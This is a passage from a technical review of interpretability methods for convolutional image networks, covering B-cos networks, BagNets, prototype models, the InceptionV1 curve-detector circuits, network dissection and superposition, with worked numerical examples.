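The penalty ties the trained weights to the algorithm, so the column for λ = 1 shows how interpretability affects accuracy. At every training-set size on all four collections, the network with λ = 1 was less accurate than the one with λ = 0, though often by less than the variation between runs. When trained on all of MinC-2500, it was seven points less accurate than the network with λ = 0 and five points less accurate than the one with a random start. With all the data, the network with λ = 1 beat the random start only on DTD.

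### Are the trained filters still wavelets?

In one of several checks, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each trained filter's weights were from summing to zero, as a wavelet's must. Filters trained from a random start generally failed this test. The typical filter trained from a scattering start came much closer to zero, although the worst filter in each network moved further away as the training data increased. The penalty limited these deviations. As they point out, passing this test doesn't make a filter a wavelet, since many shapes have weights that sum to zero.

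In a more demanding test, they searched for the true wavelet closest to each trained filter and measured the remaining difference. Filters that had moved less were closer to a wavelet, but among filters that had moved equally far, those from a scattering start were closer than those from a random start. They also compared the direction, frequency and width of each best-fitting wavelet with the original values. The three properties hardly changed with λ = 1, but changed substantially with λ = 0 on every collection except EuroSAT.

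The most accurate networks in their family are therefore often the ones whose filters have moved furthest from the original algorithm. Zhang and colleagues say that a trained network "roughly retains" its initial interpretation, which seems about right for λ = 1. But "roughly" is vague, because there is no agreed distance at which a network stops computing scattering statistics. Even a small movement of the weights can change some answers a lot, since its effects can accumulate through six blocks.

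These tests also concern the shapes of individual filters, but a trained channel can be a sum of several filtered channels, each with its own wavelet-like filter, and such a sum may no longer correspond to any of the original statistics. The weights between different channels all start at zero, so any that become nonzero during training add something the scattering algorithm did not contain. Zhang and colleagues restrict which channels can mix, partly to preserve the organisation of the original transform. This restriction may be one reason for the 12-point deficit on MinC-2500, since the competing network mixes all of its channels. However, that network also has nearly four times as many parameters and uses eight wavelet directions instead of four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra mixing on accuracy.

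## Can a stack of convolutions be summarised exactly without reading each one?

Named channels and fixed filters both leave a lot of channel mixing unexplained. Another approach is to work out what the layers jointly do to a particular image, without interpreting each one. The first section noted that a stack of convolutions without ReLUs or pooling would be equivalent to one large linear operation. A network with ReLUs is similar, except that the operation depends on the image.

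### One matrix per image

A ReLU in effect multiplies every value by either 1 or 0. Once the network has processed an image x, we know all these factors. Each layer then acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix, W(x), that maps the image directly to the output.

A tiny network can measure the contrast between two pixels a and b by computing ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). For the image (3, 1), only the first term is active, so W(x) is the row (1, −1). For (1, 3), only the second term is active, so the row is (−1, 1). The output is 2 in both cases. For the first image, multiplying each weight by its pixel gives contributions of 3 and −1. Researchers call such networks dynamic linear because they apply a linear operation that depends on the input.

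Biases make the summary incomplete, because the output becomes W(x)x + b(x), and b(x) doesn't come from any pixel. The edge filter from the first section, which has a bias of −5, outputs 25 at the dark-to-bright edge, with 30 coming from the pixels and −5 from the bias. In a deep network, b(x) combines the biases of all the layers and depends on which ReLUs are active.

Even without biases, the matrix of a ReLU network is hard to read. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the row for one class has 150,528 weights, one for each number in the image. People usually can't recognise the object in a picture of these weights. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the methods below to networks for graphs, notes that the weights a ReLU network applies to an input don't generally align with that input.

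### A unit that rewards resemblance

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the network so that its matrices would be easier to read. They replaced the weighted sum in every convolution with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here x is the vector of values under the filter, and ŵ is the filter's weight vector scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. B sets how strongly the unit penalises a poor match. With B = 1, the extra factor is 1 and the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum.

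Let x be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let B be 2. For the weight vector (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The weight vector (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x, so its weighted sum is 5, its cosine is 1 and its output is 5. Ordinary units with these weights would give 3 and 5. No weight vector of length 1 can give more than 5, the length of x.

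Although the cosine depends on x, it is just a number once we know x, and we can fold it into the weights. The first unit then has the row 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and the second keeps (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the two units form a layer, and a second layer has one unit with weights (0, 1). This unit receives (1.8, 5), its cosine is 0.94, and it outputs 4.70. We can now collapse both layers into one row:

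```
second layer      first layer        both layers

(0, 0.94)    ×    ( 0.6   0   )  =   (0.56, 0.75)
                  ( 0.6   0.8 )
```

Applying this row to (3, 4) gives contributions of 1.69 and 3.01 (calculated before rounding), which add up to 4.70. The same procedure works for a hundred layers.

The row is valid only for the input (3, 4), because another input would have different cosines. Rudin and colleagues' argument that a perfect explanation could replace the black box therefore doesn't apply here, because getting the matrix for a new image requires running the network.

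### Why training turns the weights towards the input

An ordinary unit can increase its output by enlarging its weights. With the weights (10, 0), it would output 30 for the input (3, 4) while ignoring the second value. A B-cos unit has weights of fixed length, so for a given input, it can increase its output only by turning its weight vector towards that input. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, and the score reaches its upper limit only if every unit aligns with its input. Over many images, this should turn the weights towards patterns that images of the same class share.

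Böhle and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clusters of points. The best weights for an ordinary linear classifier define the boundary between the clusters, so when the researchers moved one cluster, the weights for the other changed too. With a large B, the best weights pointed at the cluster they were meant to recognise, wherever the other one was. These weights are easier to interpret because they resemble an example of the class.

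This argument establishes only a tendency, because one weight vector can't align with every image, and later B-cos networks include normalisation layers, which rescale the units' outputs and so remove the strict upper limit. But the experiments support the argument. In a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, raising B from 1 to 2.5 made the objects in the summaries much easier to recognise. Accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, 93.8% at 1.25, 93.2% at 2 and 92.4% at 2.5.

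The original B-cos design had no biases, ReLUs, max pooling or normalisation layers. A longer study by Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, brought back normalisation but removed its biases. In their tests on small networks, with two common kinds of normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the top class's lead over the runner-up, so a map of pixel contributions would have missed the main reason for those decisions.

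### Summaries that stop halfway

We can also stop multiplying the matrices at any layer. The result shows which pixels produced a channel's value at a given position, and the remaining matrices show how much that value contributed to the class score. For a given image, B-cos networks therefore let us trace a channel's value back to the pixels and forward to the class score, which is more than the designs in the previous sections allow for their deep channels.

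Böhle, Fritz and Schiele used these partial summaries to study a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. Some channels in layer 38 responded to simple shapes such as curves. Some in layer 87 responded to hands, wheels, faces and eyes, and one in layer 120 responded to streetcars. For each of five channels in layer 87, the researchers checked by hand 100 images that produced strong responses, and all 100 showed the expected feature. One of the five channels responded to watermarks. They note that a watermark can help a classifier if it appears mostly in pictures of certain classes, so a channel like this may reveal a flaw in the data.

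We don't know how many of the other channels are as easy to name as these five examples. The test also covered only strong responses, as did the crowd workers' judgements in the first section. The partial summaries add a picture of the pattern in each image that produced the response, so a viewer has less to guess than with the images alone.

The pictures show less than the exact summary because the software leaves out pixels with negative contributions and makes those with small weights nearly transparent. It can show the weights in colour because the network receives six numbers per pixel: red, green and blue, plus 1 minus each of them. With only three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could not contribute.

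### How well the summaries point to the object

Böhle and colleagues compare summaries numerically with a test called the grid pointing game. They join nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and pass it through the network. For each class, they measure the share of positive contributions to the class's score that falls on that class's photograph. This share would be about 11% if the contributions were spread evenly. The test uses 500 grids made from photographs that the network classified correctly and with the most confidence.

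In the 2023 study, a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, while Integrated Gradients, a popular saliency method, scored about 27% on the ordinary ResNet-50. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of network using each network's own linear summary. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 21.4% and a B-cos version scored 87.4%.

Despite the low score, the ordinary network's summary describes its calculation exactly, apart from the biases. The score is low because the positive contributions are scattered over all nine photographs, where negative ones presumably cancel many of them. For exact summaries, the pointing game therefore measures how far the network's calculation confines positive contributions to the right photograph. It doesn't test where in that photograph they fall, so a network that recognised every bird by a patch of sky beside it could still get a perfect score.

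How much accuracy B-cos networks lose depends on the architecture and the training. After standard training on ImageNet, the convolutional B-cos networks in the 2023 study were between 0.2 and 2.0 points less accurate than the ordinary versions. In most cases the gap disappeared when the ordinary networks also had no biases, which suggests that much of the loss comes from removing biases rather than from the cosine factor. With a longer training recipe, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, 2.1 points below the ordinary version. B-cos ConvNeXt networks lost between 4.4 and 5.0 points, although Böhle and colleagues note that ConvNeXt's designers had tuned the recipe for the ordinary version. The original B-cos implementation also increased computing time by up to 60%.

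### Converting a trained network

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues convert existing ones. They observe that an ordinary ReLU network is a B-cos network with B = 1, except that it has biases and its weight vectors can have any length.

The first layer needs to accept six colour values instead of three. After the usual centring, a colour with value v has a complement with value −v. Arya and colleagues split each first-layer weight w into w/2 for the colour and −w/2 for the complement. Together these contribute (w/2)v + (−w/2)(−v) = wv, so the network's answers have not changed so far, and its summaries are just as hard to read. They then set B to 2, delete the biases and continue training. A converted ResNet-18 scored 47.2% in the pointing game with its biases and 87.6% without them, while its accuracy hardly changed.

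The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The third row starts from a ResNet-50 that had already had longer and better training.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, better original training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |

Three of the converted networks are more accurate than the originals, but they also had up to 90 more passes over the training data, which may account for some of the improvement. The strongest network (third row) lost 3.6 points of accuracy when converted. A B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch with the longer recipe in the 2023 study reached 79.5%, so the design itself doesn't seem to require a loss this large.

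Arya and colleagues also converted the image half of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The converted network kept much of CLIP's ability to classify images without task-specific training. Explaining the match between a text and the whole image gave diffuse maps, but explaining only the positions most similar to the text gave sharp ones. Because the same network produced both kinds of map, a user also needs to know which quantity a map explains.

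*B-cos LM* (2025) extends the method to language models by converting pretrained ones, and *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies it to models that generate images. *FaCT* (2025) adds a sparse autoencoder to image classifiers. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's channel values as a longer list with only a few active entries. Its encoder has no biases, so each entry is an exact linear combination of the layer's channels for the given image. A user can then trace the entry back to the pixels, but someone still has to work out what it stands for.

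### When the exact account is hard to read

Some B-cos networks in the 2023 study produced maps that highlighted the edges of the image, whatever the photograph showed. The maps were correct, because the networks had learned to use the edges in place of the missing biases. The edges gave every class a high score, and the object then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. Subtracting the average score of all classes made the object visible again in the maps. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training target so that training encouraged negative evidence less, and the maps then concentrated on the object.

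*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) adds smoothing steps to the network to reduce aliasing, a distortion that can arise when a network shrinks a feature map by skipping positions. Aliasing had left artefacts in the explanation maps that could distract a radiologist. The paper reports clearer maps and competitive accuracy on two collections of X-rays.

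In both cases, the researchers fixed the explanation by changing the network. Blurring the map afterwards would have made it look better, but it would no longer have matched the calculation. A clean map shows that the evidence lies in sensible places, but it doesn't prove that the network uses medically sensible evidence.

### Stored examples that lead back to pixels

To show where a match lies, ProtoPNet enlarges a coarse similarity map. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, give a simple counterexample to this practice. Two 3 × 3 filters each copy the value to the upper left of their centre, and the second filter moves two pixels at a time:

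```
image        after filter 1     after filter 2

1  0  0      0  0  0            0  0
0  0  0      0  1  0            0  1
0  0  0      0  0  0
```

Enlarging the last grid would highlight the bottom right of the image, even though the activation came from the top left. Trained networks are unlikely to shift everything this neatly, but the example shows that a position in the last grid need not correspond to the same position in the image.

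*Keep the Faith* leaves ProtoPNet's ordinary encoder in place and uses Shapley values to explain each similarity. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the similarity when we add it to every possible set of other pixels. The number of sets doubles with each additional pixel, so the method approximates the values. Its maps did over a thousand times better than ProtoPNet's on a test that removes important pixels. The method improves the explanation of a trained network but doesn't make the network itself easier to read.

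*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a B-cos encoder to turn a whole image into one vector, which it compares with the vectors of several stored training images from each class. The comparison is also a B-cos operation, and a class's score is the sum of its similarities plus a fixed constant, so the exact summary covers everything from the pixels to the score except that constant. A user sees how strongly each stored image matched, which pixels of the new image contributed, and which pixels of the stored image produced its vector. *COMIX* (2025) also combines prototypes with a B-cos encoder.

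Some of these maps highlighted odd evidence. The stored examples for "cat" emphasised the eyes, and a photograph with only one eye visible received a low score. One stored example for "person" highlighted two ceiling lights, which the network may have taken for eyes. A stored example for "monitor" included the keyboard. Some maps for chest X-rays covered most of the picture and were hard to interpret.

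SIC was about as accurate as ordinary networks on Pascal VOC and the X-rays, but 3.7 points less accurate on 120 dog breeds. Wolf and colleagues say that a plain B-cos network lacks global explanations because it computes a new matrix for every image, whereas SIC's stored examples stay the same. Users can inspect these examples, but as with ProtoPNet, they can't tell which property of the highlighted regions made those regions match.

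### BagNets and the evidence from small patches

A much simpler way to get an exact summary is to keep distant parts of the image separate until the end. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced many of the 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1×1 convolutions, which limits the receptive field in the last layer to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting network, called a BagNet, scores each patch for every class and averages the scores over the image.

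Suppose four patches score 6, 2, 0 and 0 for "bicycle". The class's score is their average, 2, of which the first patch contributes 1.5. If someone paints over that patch and its score drops to 0, the average falls by 1.5 to 0.5, and the fall would be the same whatever the other three patches showed. (Real patches overlap, so painting over one also affects its neighbours.) The network ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge remark that an image of five separate wheels would therefore provide more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

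Farvardin and Chapman's Feature-Align CNN also averages evidence over positions, but each position in its last layer can depend on a large part of the image. In a BagNet, nothing outside a patch affects that patch's score. *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives the prototype network ProtoPNet a BagNet encoder so that the patch shown to the user matches the region the network used.

BagNets are surprisingly accurate, given that they can't use the shape of anything larger than a patch. With patches 33 pixels across, the right class was among the top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. BagNets are less accurate than ResNet-50 and also slower. They processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink their feature maps less.

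Brendel and Bethge also tested how closely ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They masked patches of an image one at a time and then all at once, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In a BagNet, the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks relied more on interactions between distant parts of the image. Adding up local evidence therefore roughly describes VGG-16 reasonably well, but is less accurate for its successors.

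Brendel and Bethge define interpretability as the way the network combines evidence from patches, and they do not claim to explain how it scores each patch. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels contains 3,267 colour values, which pass through dozens of ordinary convolutions. We can see from the highest-scoring patches that the network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold their catch up for the camera. But we can't tell from the patch score alone whether the fingers would be enough without the green, or whether a different fish patch with the same score got that score because of scales or water.

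### Two identical maps with different causes

B-cos contributions need to be interpreted more cautiously than BagNet scores, because a pixel can affect the output even when its contribution is zero. For the input (3, 4), the earlier unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.8, all of which the summary attributes to the first value. Changing the second value to 0 raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The second value's contribution is zero in both cases, because the summary treats the cosine as a constant.

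*SIC* offers a proof that B-cos explanations satisfy a set of established axioms. One of them is sensitivity, which *Keep the Faith* defines as the rule that a feature's contribution should not be zero if changing the feature changes the prediction. The example above breaks this version of the rule, but the proof may rely on a narrower one, such as one that compares the input only with an input of zeros. Contributions show how the calculation for this image adds up, not what would happen if the image were different.

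The same limitation appears when we compare images. For example, a B-cos network might take two pixels as input, each recorded as (brightness, 1 − brightness), so white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5). Its first layer has one unit aligned with two white pixels and another aligned with a white pixel followed by a black one. A second-layer unit with equal weights for both outputs the score. B is 2 throughout, and the first pixel is always white.

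| Second pixel | "Two white" unit | "White, black" unit | Contribution of first pixel | Contribution of second pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Black | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Mid-grey | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 1.30 |

The first two images have the same contribution map and the same score, but one score comes mainly from uniform brightness and the other from an edge. Drawing the weights in colour would help a little, because the second pixel would appear light grey in one picture and dark grey in the other. The image with the mid-grey pixel scores higher than both, because both units respond fairly well and the second layer gives a higher score when they respond equally. A viewer who saw only the first two pictures might reasonably conclude that the network responds to either a uniform patch or a sharp edge, and would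 need to know the weights to predict that an image with neither would score higher.

A partial summary that stops at the first layer distinguishes the white image from the black one, since it shows which of the two units supplied most of the score. That is enough here because we chose the units' weights ourselves and know what they detect. In a DenseNet, it would show that one photograph relied on channel 137 and another on channel 412, and we would still have to find out what those channels detect.

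## Can the convolutions of an ordinary trained network be understood afterwards?

To find out what channels 137 and 412 detect in an ordinary network, researchers have to study the network after training. This work is post-hoc, but it examines the network's own weights and tests whether ordinary training gives convolutions any content that people can interpret. The most thorough study covers ten channels of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014.

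### Ten channels that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw artificially. The ten curve-detecting channels are in layer 3b, early enough in the network that a person can follow every path back to the pixels.

The researchers separate four claims that calling a channel a curve detector might involve. The first is that curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that tends to appear with them. The second is that the channel responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. The third is that it has no other meaningful function. The fourth is that the ten channels together cover all orientations.

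They tested the first claim with feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a channel respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure also rewarded variety. This is good evidence that curves cause the response, since everything in such an image is there because it raised the response. But it covers only the strongest responses, and weaker ones might have other causes.

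To check this, the researchers focused on one channel, 3b:379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Without seeing the channel's values, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The channel's values separated the groups cleanly. Good curves produced strong responses, imperfect curves produced weaker ones, and curves in the wrong orientation produced the most negative values (before the ReLU).

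The result is less clear-cut when we consider how often each response occurs. Strong responses are rare. Most positive responses are weak and come from images that Cammarata had not classed as curves. The researchers therefore weighted each response by its size, so one response of 100 counts as much as a hundred responses of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the channel's output. The researchers suspect that labelling errors and noisy images explain much of the rest, because pictures of what drove the response often revealed faint curves. But they made these pictures by visualising the previous layer's channels, which include simpler curve detectors, so curves may appear in the pictures rather easily. The claim that the channel has no second function is therefore the least secure of the four.

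The remaining tests used rotated photographs and drawn curves. As a photograph turned, one channel's response fell and the next channel's rose. Simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Drawn angles activated the channel less than curves did, and rounding the corner increased the response.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the response by several standard deviations, so the name, like that of Pan and Zhang's "vertical line" channel, is accurate only for normal images. The ten channels also leave gaps in the orientations they cover, though some other channels that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill them.

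One layer later, in 4a, naming channels becomes more subjective. Channel 4a:406 seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds unexpectedly at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so "tilted circle" is a better name.

### How the weights build a curve

*Curve Detectors* mostly answers the first of our three questions, what a channel responds to. *Zoom In* takes up the second, how the weights produce that response. The main inputs to a 3b curve detector are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from layer 3a. Each input channel has its own 5×5 slice of weights. For an arch detector, the slice for the simpler arch detector looks roughly like this (the numbers are made up):

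```
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

A large arch passes through all five positions that have a weight of 1. If the simpler detector outputs 2 at each of them, the sum is 10. A straight line along the top row passes through only three of these positions, and the simpler detector might output 1 at each, for a sum of 3. With a bias of −4, the arch produces 6 and the line produces 0 after the ReLU. The slice for a detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same path, so pieces of an upside-down arch count as evidence against an arch.

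The weight of 1 in the middle of the top row means that a piece of arch at this position is evidence for a larger arch. We can interpret this weight, unlike the one on channel 137 in the first section, because we know what both channels it connects respond to.

The earlier layers work in a similar way. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, edge filters combine into rough lines, rough lines into proper lines and simple curves, and these into the curves of layer 3b. At each step, the positive weights follow the outline of the shape. The ten curve detectors are rotated copies of roughly the same circuit, and many of the channels that feed them are rotated copies too. Someone who understands one copy largely understands the others, which Shah says reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

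This account simplifies the network in two ways. InceptionV1 has a 1×1 convolution before many of its larger ones to reduce the number of channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the two together into a single set of weights, ignoring the ReLU between them. They also leave aside many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

### Writing the weights by hand

If the explanation is right, someone should be able to use it to build a curve detector. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* without copying the trained weights. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of channels over five layers. The handwritten network has around 50,000 weights. Its responses to curves that the researchers drew in various sizes and orientations approximated those of the trained channels.

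*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) concludes from this that the researchers had broken down this part of InceptionV1 accurately. The experiment is stronger evidence than a diagram, because a wrong description of the steps would probably have produced a network that didn't work. However, Shah points out that the handwritten network does not handle colours and textures as the original does. The experiment shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, but finding a curve in a photograph of fur presumably depends on some of the weights that the explanation leaves out.

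Another check is to edit the trained network, because a correct explanation should predict the edit's effect. When Olah's team removed a channel that responds to right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This result is relevant to the third question, about the decision, but only for one channel.

Some evidence suggests that other networks build shapes in the same way. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but describes the evidence for such similarity as anecdotal. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined a circle detector in AlexNet by removing the connections that a given response did not need. Arcs at different rotations relied on separate sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared one set. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025),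 a transformer combines colour contrasts into lines and lines into curves. Transformers are built quite differently, so this sequence probably comes more from the task than from convolution.

### A network that plans its moves

Curve detection is an early step in classification. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of task in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They partly reverse-engineered a convolutional network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same convolutions repeatedly and keeps its feature maps from one pass to the next.

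Each position in a feature map corresponds to a square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels associated with particular directions, whose activity at a square indicates a planned move there. They also found filters that extend these plans. For example, if the channel for "right" is active on one square, a positive weight on the left-hand neighbour activates the square to its right on the next pass, then the one after that, and so on. Other filters extend a path backwards. The size of the activations helps determine which competing path survives and when the network drops one.

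This resembles a classical search from both ends of a route, except that the network processes each box separately instead of the whole board at once. The explanation covers what the channels hold and how the convolutions change it, so it answers the first two questions for an algorithm that runs over many steps.

A network might not use a plan that can be read from its activations. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a Sokoban network of the same design. They trained linear classifiers to read the planned moves from the feature maps, then altered the activations to represent a different plan. The network's moves changed accordingly.

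Sokoban is unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. Unlike a photograph, it has a small grid of squares and a known set of moves, and the network can be compared with well-understood search algorithms.

### Giving every channel a name

Studying the curve detectors took months. Instead, Zhou, Bau and colleagues automated the naming in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

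For each channel, the method marks the strongest 0.5% of its values over all images and positions. It then scores how well the marked areas match the areas labelled for each concept by dividing their shared area by their combined area. Zhang, Wu and Zhu's part scores are based on the same measure.

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of its best-scoring concept. This threshold is low. If a channel marks 100 positions and a concept covers 100, an overlap of just 8 gives 8/192, or 0.042, although the channel's other 92 marked positions lie outside the concept. But a very selective channel, whose 100 marked positions all lie on an object that covers 2,400, gets the same score, so we can't distinguish these cases from the name alone.

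Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the names given to channels by people and by the method. The workers saw pictures that highlighted the regions where a channel responded most strongly, and voted on whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. They did not know whether a person or the method had supplied it. The comparison covered only channels for which people had already found a valid description.

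| AlexNet layer | Channels people could describe | Votes for the human description | Votes for the automatic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Across the five layers, people could describe 882 of 1,376 channels, about 64%. The automatic names were consistently worse, particularly in the first layer, where the filters are easiest to read directly. This may be partly because the list of concepts has no entry for an edge at a certain angle, so the method names a colour or a texture instead.

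A classifier's answer can also be accompanied by a verbal explanation that doesn't name any of its channels. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) train separate predictors for concepts such as "green head and thorax" and pick the best-supported of several rules written by experts. A rule for a bee might require a green head, pollen on the hind legs and no fuzzy body. The explanation uses an entomologist's terms, but Mirhaji and colleagues state that it does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision, so it is not a description of the convolutions.

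### Are channels the right things to name?

A layer's channels are only one way to represent the information it contains. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the values of the 256 channels at each position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, so that every new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer could undo the rotation with the inverse matrix, so the network would give the same answers.

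The number of different concepts matched by at least one channel fell by 80% when the channels were randomly mixed. This result contradicts earlier work suggesting that a random mixture of channels is as easy to interpret as a single channel. Ordinary training tends to line concepts up with channels, even though its objective doesn't require this. One likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which distinguishes the original channels from mixtures of them.

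Accuracy does not depend on this alignment. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's upper layers on the rotated channels and got 51.7% on a scene dataset, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Concept whitening, described earlier, uses the same freedom to rotate channels, but chooses a rotation that makes some of them easier to read. Batch normalisation, which many later networks use, seemed to reduce the number of readable channels considerably.

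The rotation experiment shows that channels are more interpretable than random directions, but other directions may be more interpretable still. *Zoom In* describes an InceptionV1 channel, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this channel shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no property that they all share.

Such a channel makes the weights much harder to explain. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, each weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so we can't give it one interpretation as we did for the weight in the arch detector.

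### More features than channels

One explanation is that a layer stores more features than it has channels, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. In their main example, a channel in layer 4c of InceptionV1 responds to cars, with positive weights for car windows at the top of its kernel and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this information over several channels that respond mainly to dogs, and has no equally pure car channel.

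A small example shows how this can work. Two channels can hold three features if each feature has its own direction:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the channel values by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the channels hold (1, 0). The readings for A, B and C are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. This recovers A exactly, even though the first channel also helps store B and C.

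If A and B are both present, the channels hold (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are 0.5 each instead of 1 because the features interfere. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as close-up dogs and cars. A layer with hundreds of channels can fit a very large number of directions that interfere only slightly.

The car circuit is evidence for this explanation because the network had a pure car channel and then mixed it with others. If cars and dogs had been hard to tell apart, the network would not have had a pure car channel. But this is a single case, and we can't infer from it how many features a typical layer stores.

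### What sparse autoencoders recovered

The sparse autoencoders introduced in the previous section are meant to undo superposition. In the example above, a successful one would turn the two channel values into three values, one each for A, B and C.

Gorton (2024) applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, using lists with two to eight times as many entries as there were channels. Some entries were curve detectors for orientations that fell in the gaps between the known ones. The method also split some polysemantic channels into entries that were easier to interpret, and it showed that some channels that made no sense on their own contributed to readable features. The gaps that the 2020 study found were therefore partly a result of looking at single channels.

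It is unclear how many curve detectors there really are, since a longer list could keep dividing the circle into finer steps. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the network has one continuous feature for curves, and that all the known curve channels are computed from it. For example, we could represent an orientation θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A channel that prefers 0 degrees would compute the first number, one that prefers 90 degrees would compute the second, and one that prefers 45 degrees would add equal amounts of both. Ten such channels would then be different weighted sums of the same two numbers.

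Fel and colleagues' method groups the entries of the list into blocks, and either activates a whole block or leaves it at zero. The active blocks show which features are present, and the values within a block show which form the feature takes in the image, such as which way a curve faces. They tested the method on artificial data made by adding up known shapes such as circles and spheres. Three versions of it recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% because it broke each shape into separate pieces.

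Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so the evidence there is less direct. Fel and colleagues measured how compactly each method could describe the activations of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and blocks did better than single entries. Most of the features they found had two to four dimensions. If this is right, it may be a mistake to look for one name per channel, or even per entry. "Curve orientation" would be the name of a small group of numbers, much as "position on a map" is the name of a pair.

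Even with a better list of features, explaining a convolution requires working out how its weights turn the features of one layer into those of the next. The weights connect individual channels, but each feature on the list draws on several channels, so its connections to the next layer are sums over many weights.

### Can people predict what a channel will do?

Researchers chose most of the names in this section by looking at pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such pictures let other people predict a channel's behaviour. Participants saw reference pictures for one InceptionV1 channel and then two new photographs, and chose the one they thought would activate the channel strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

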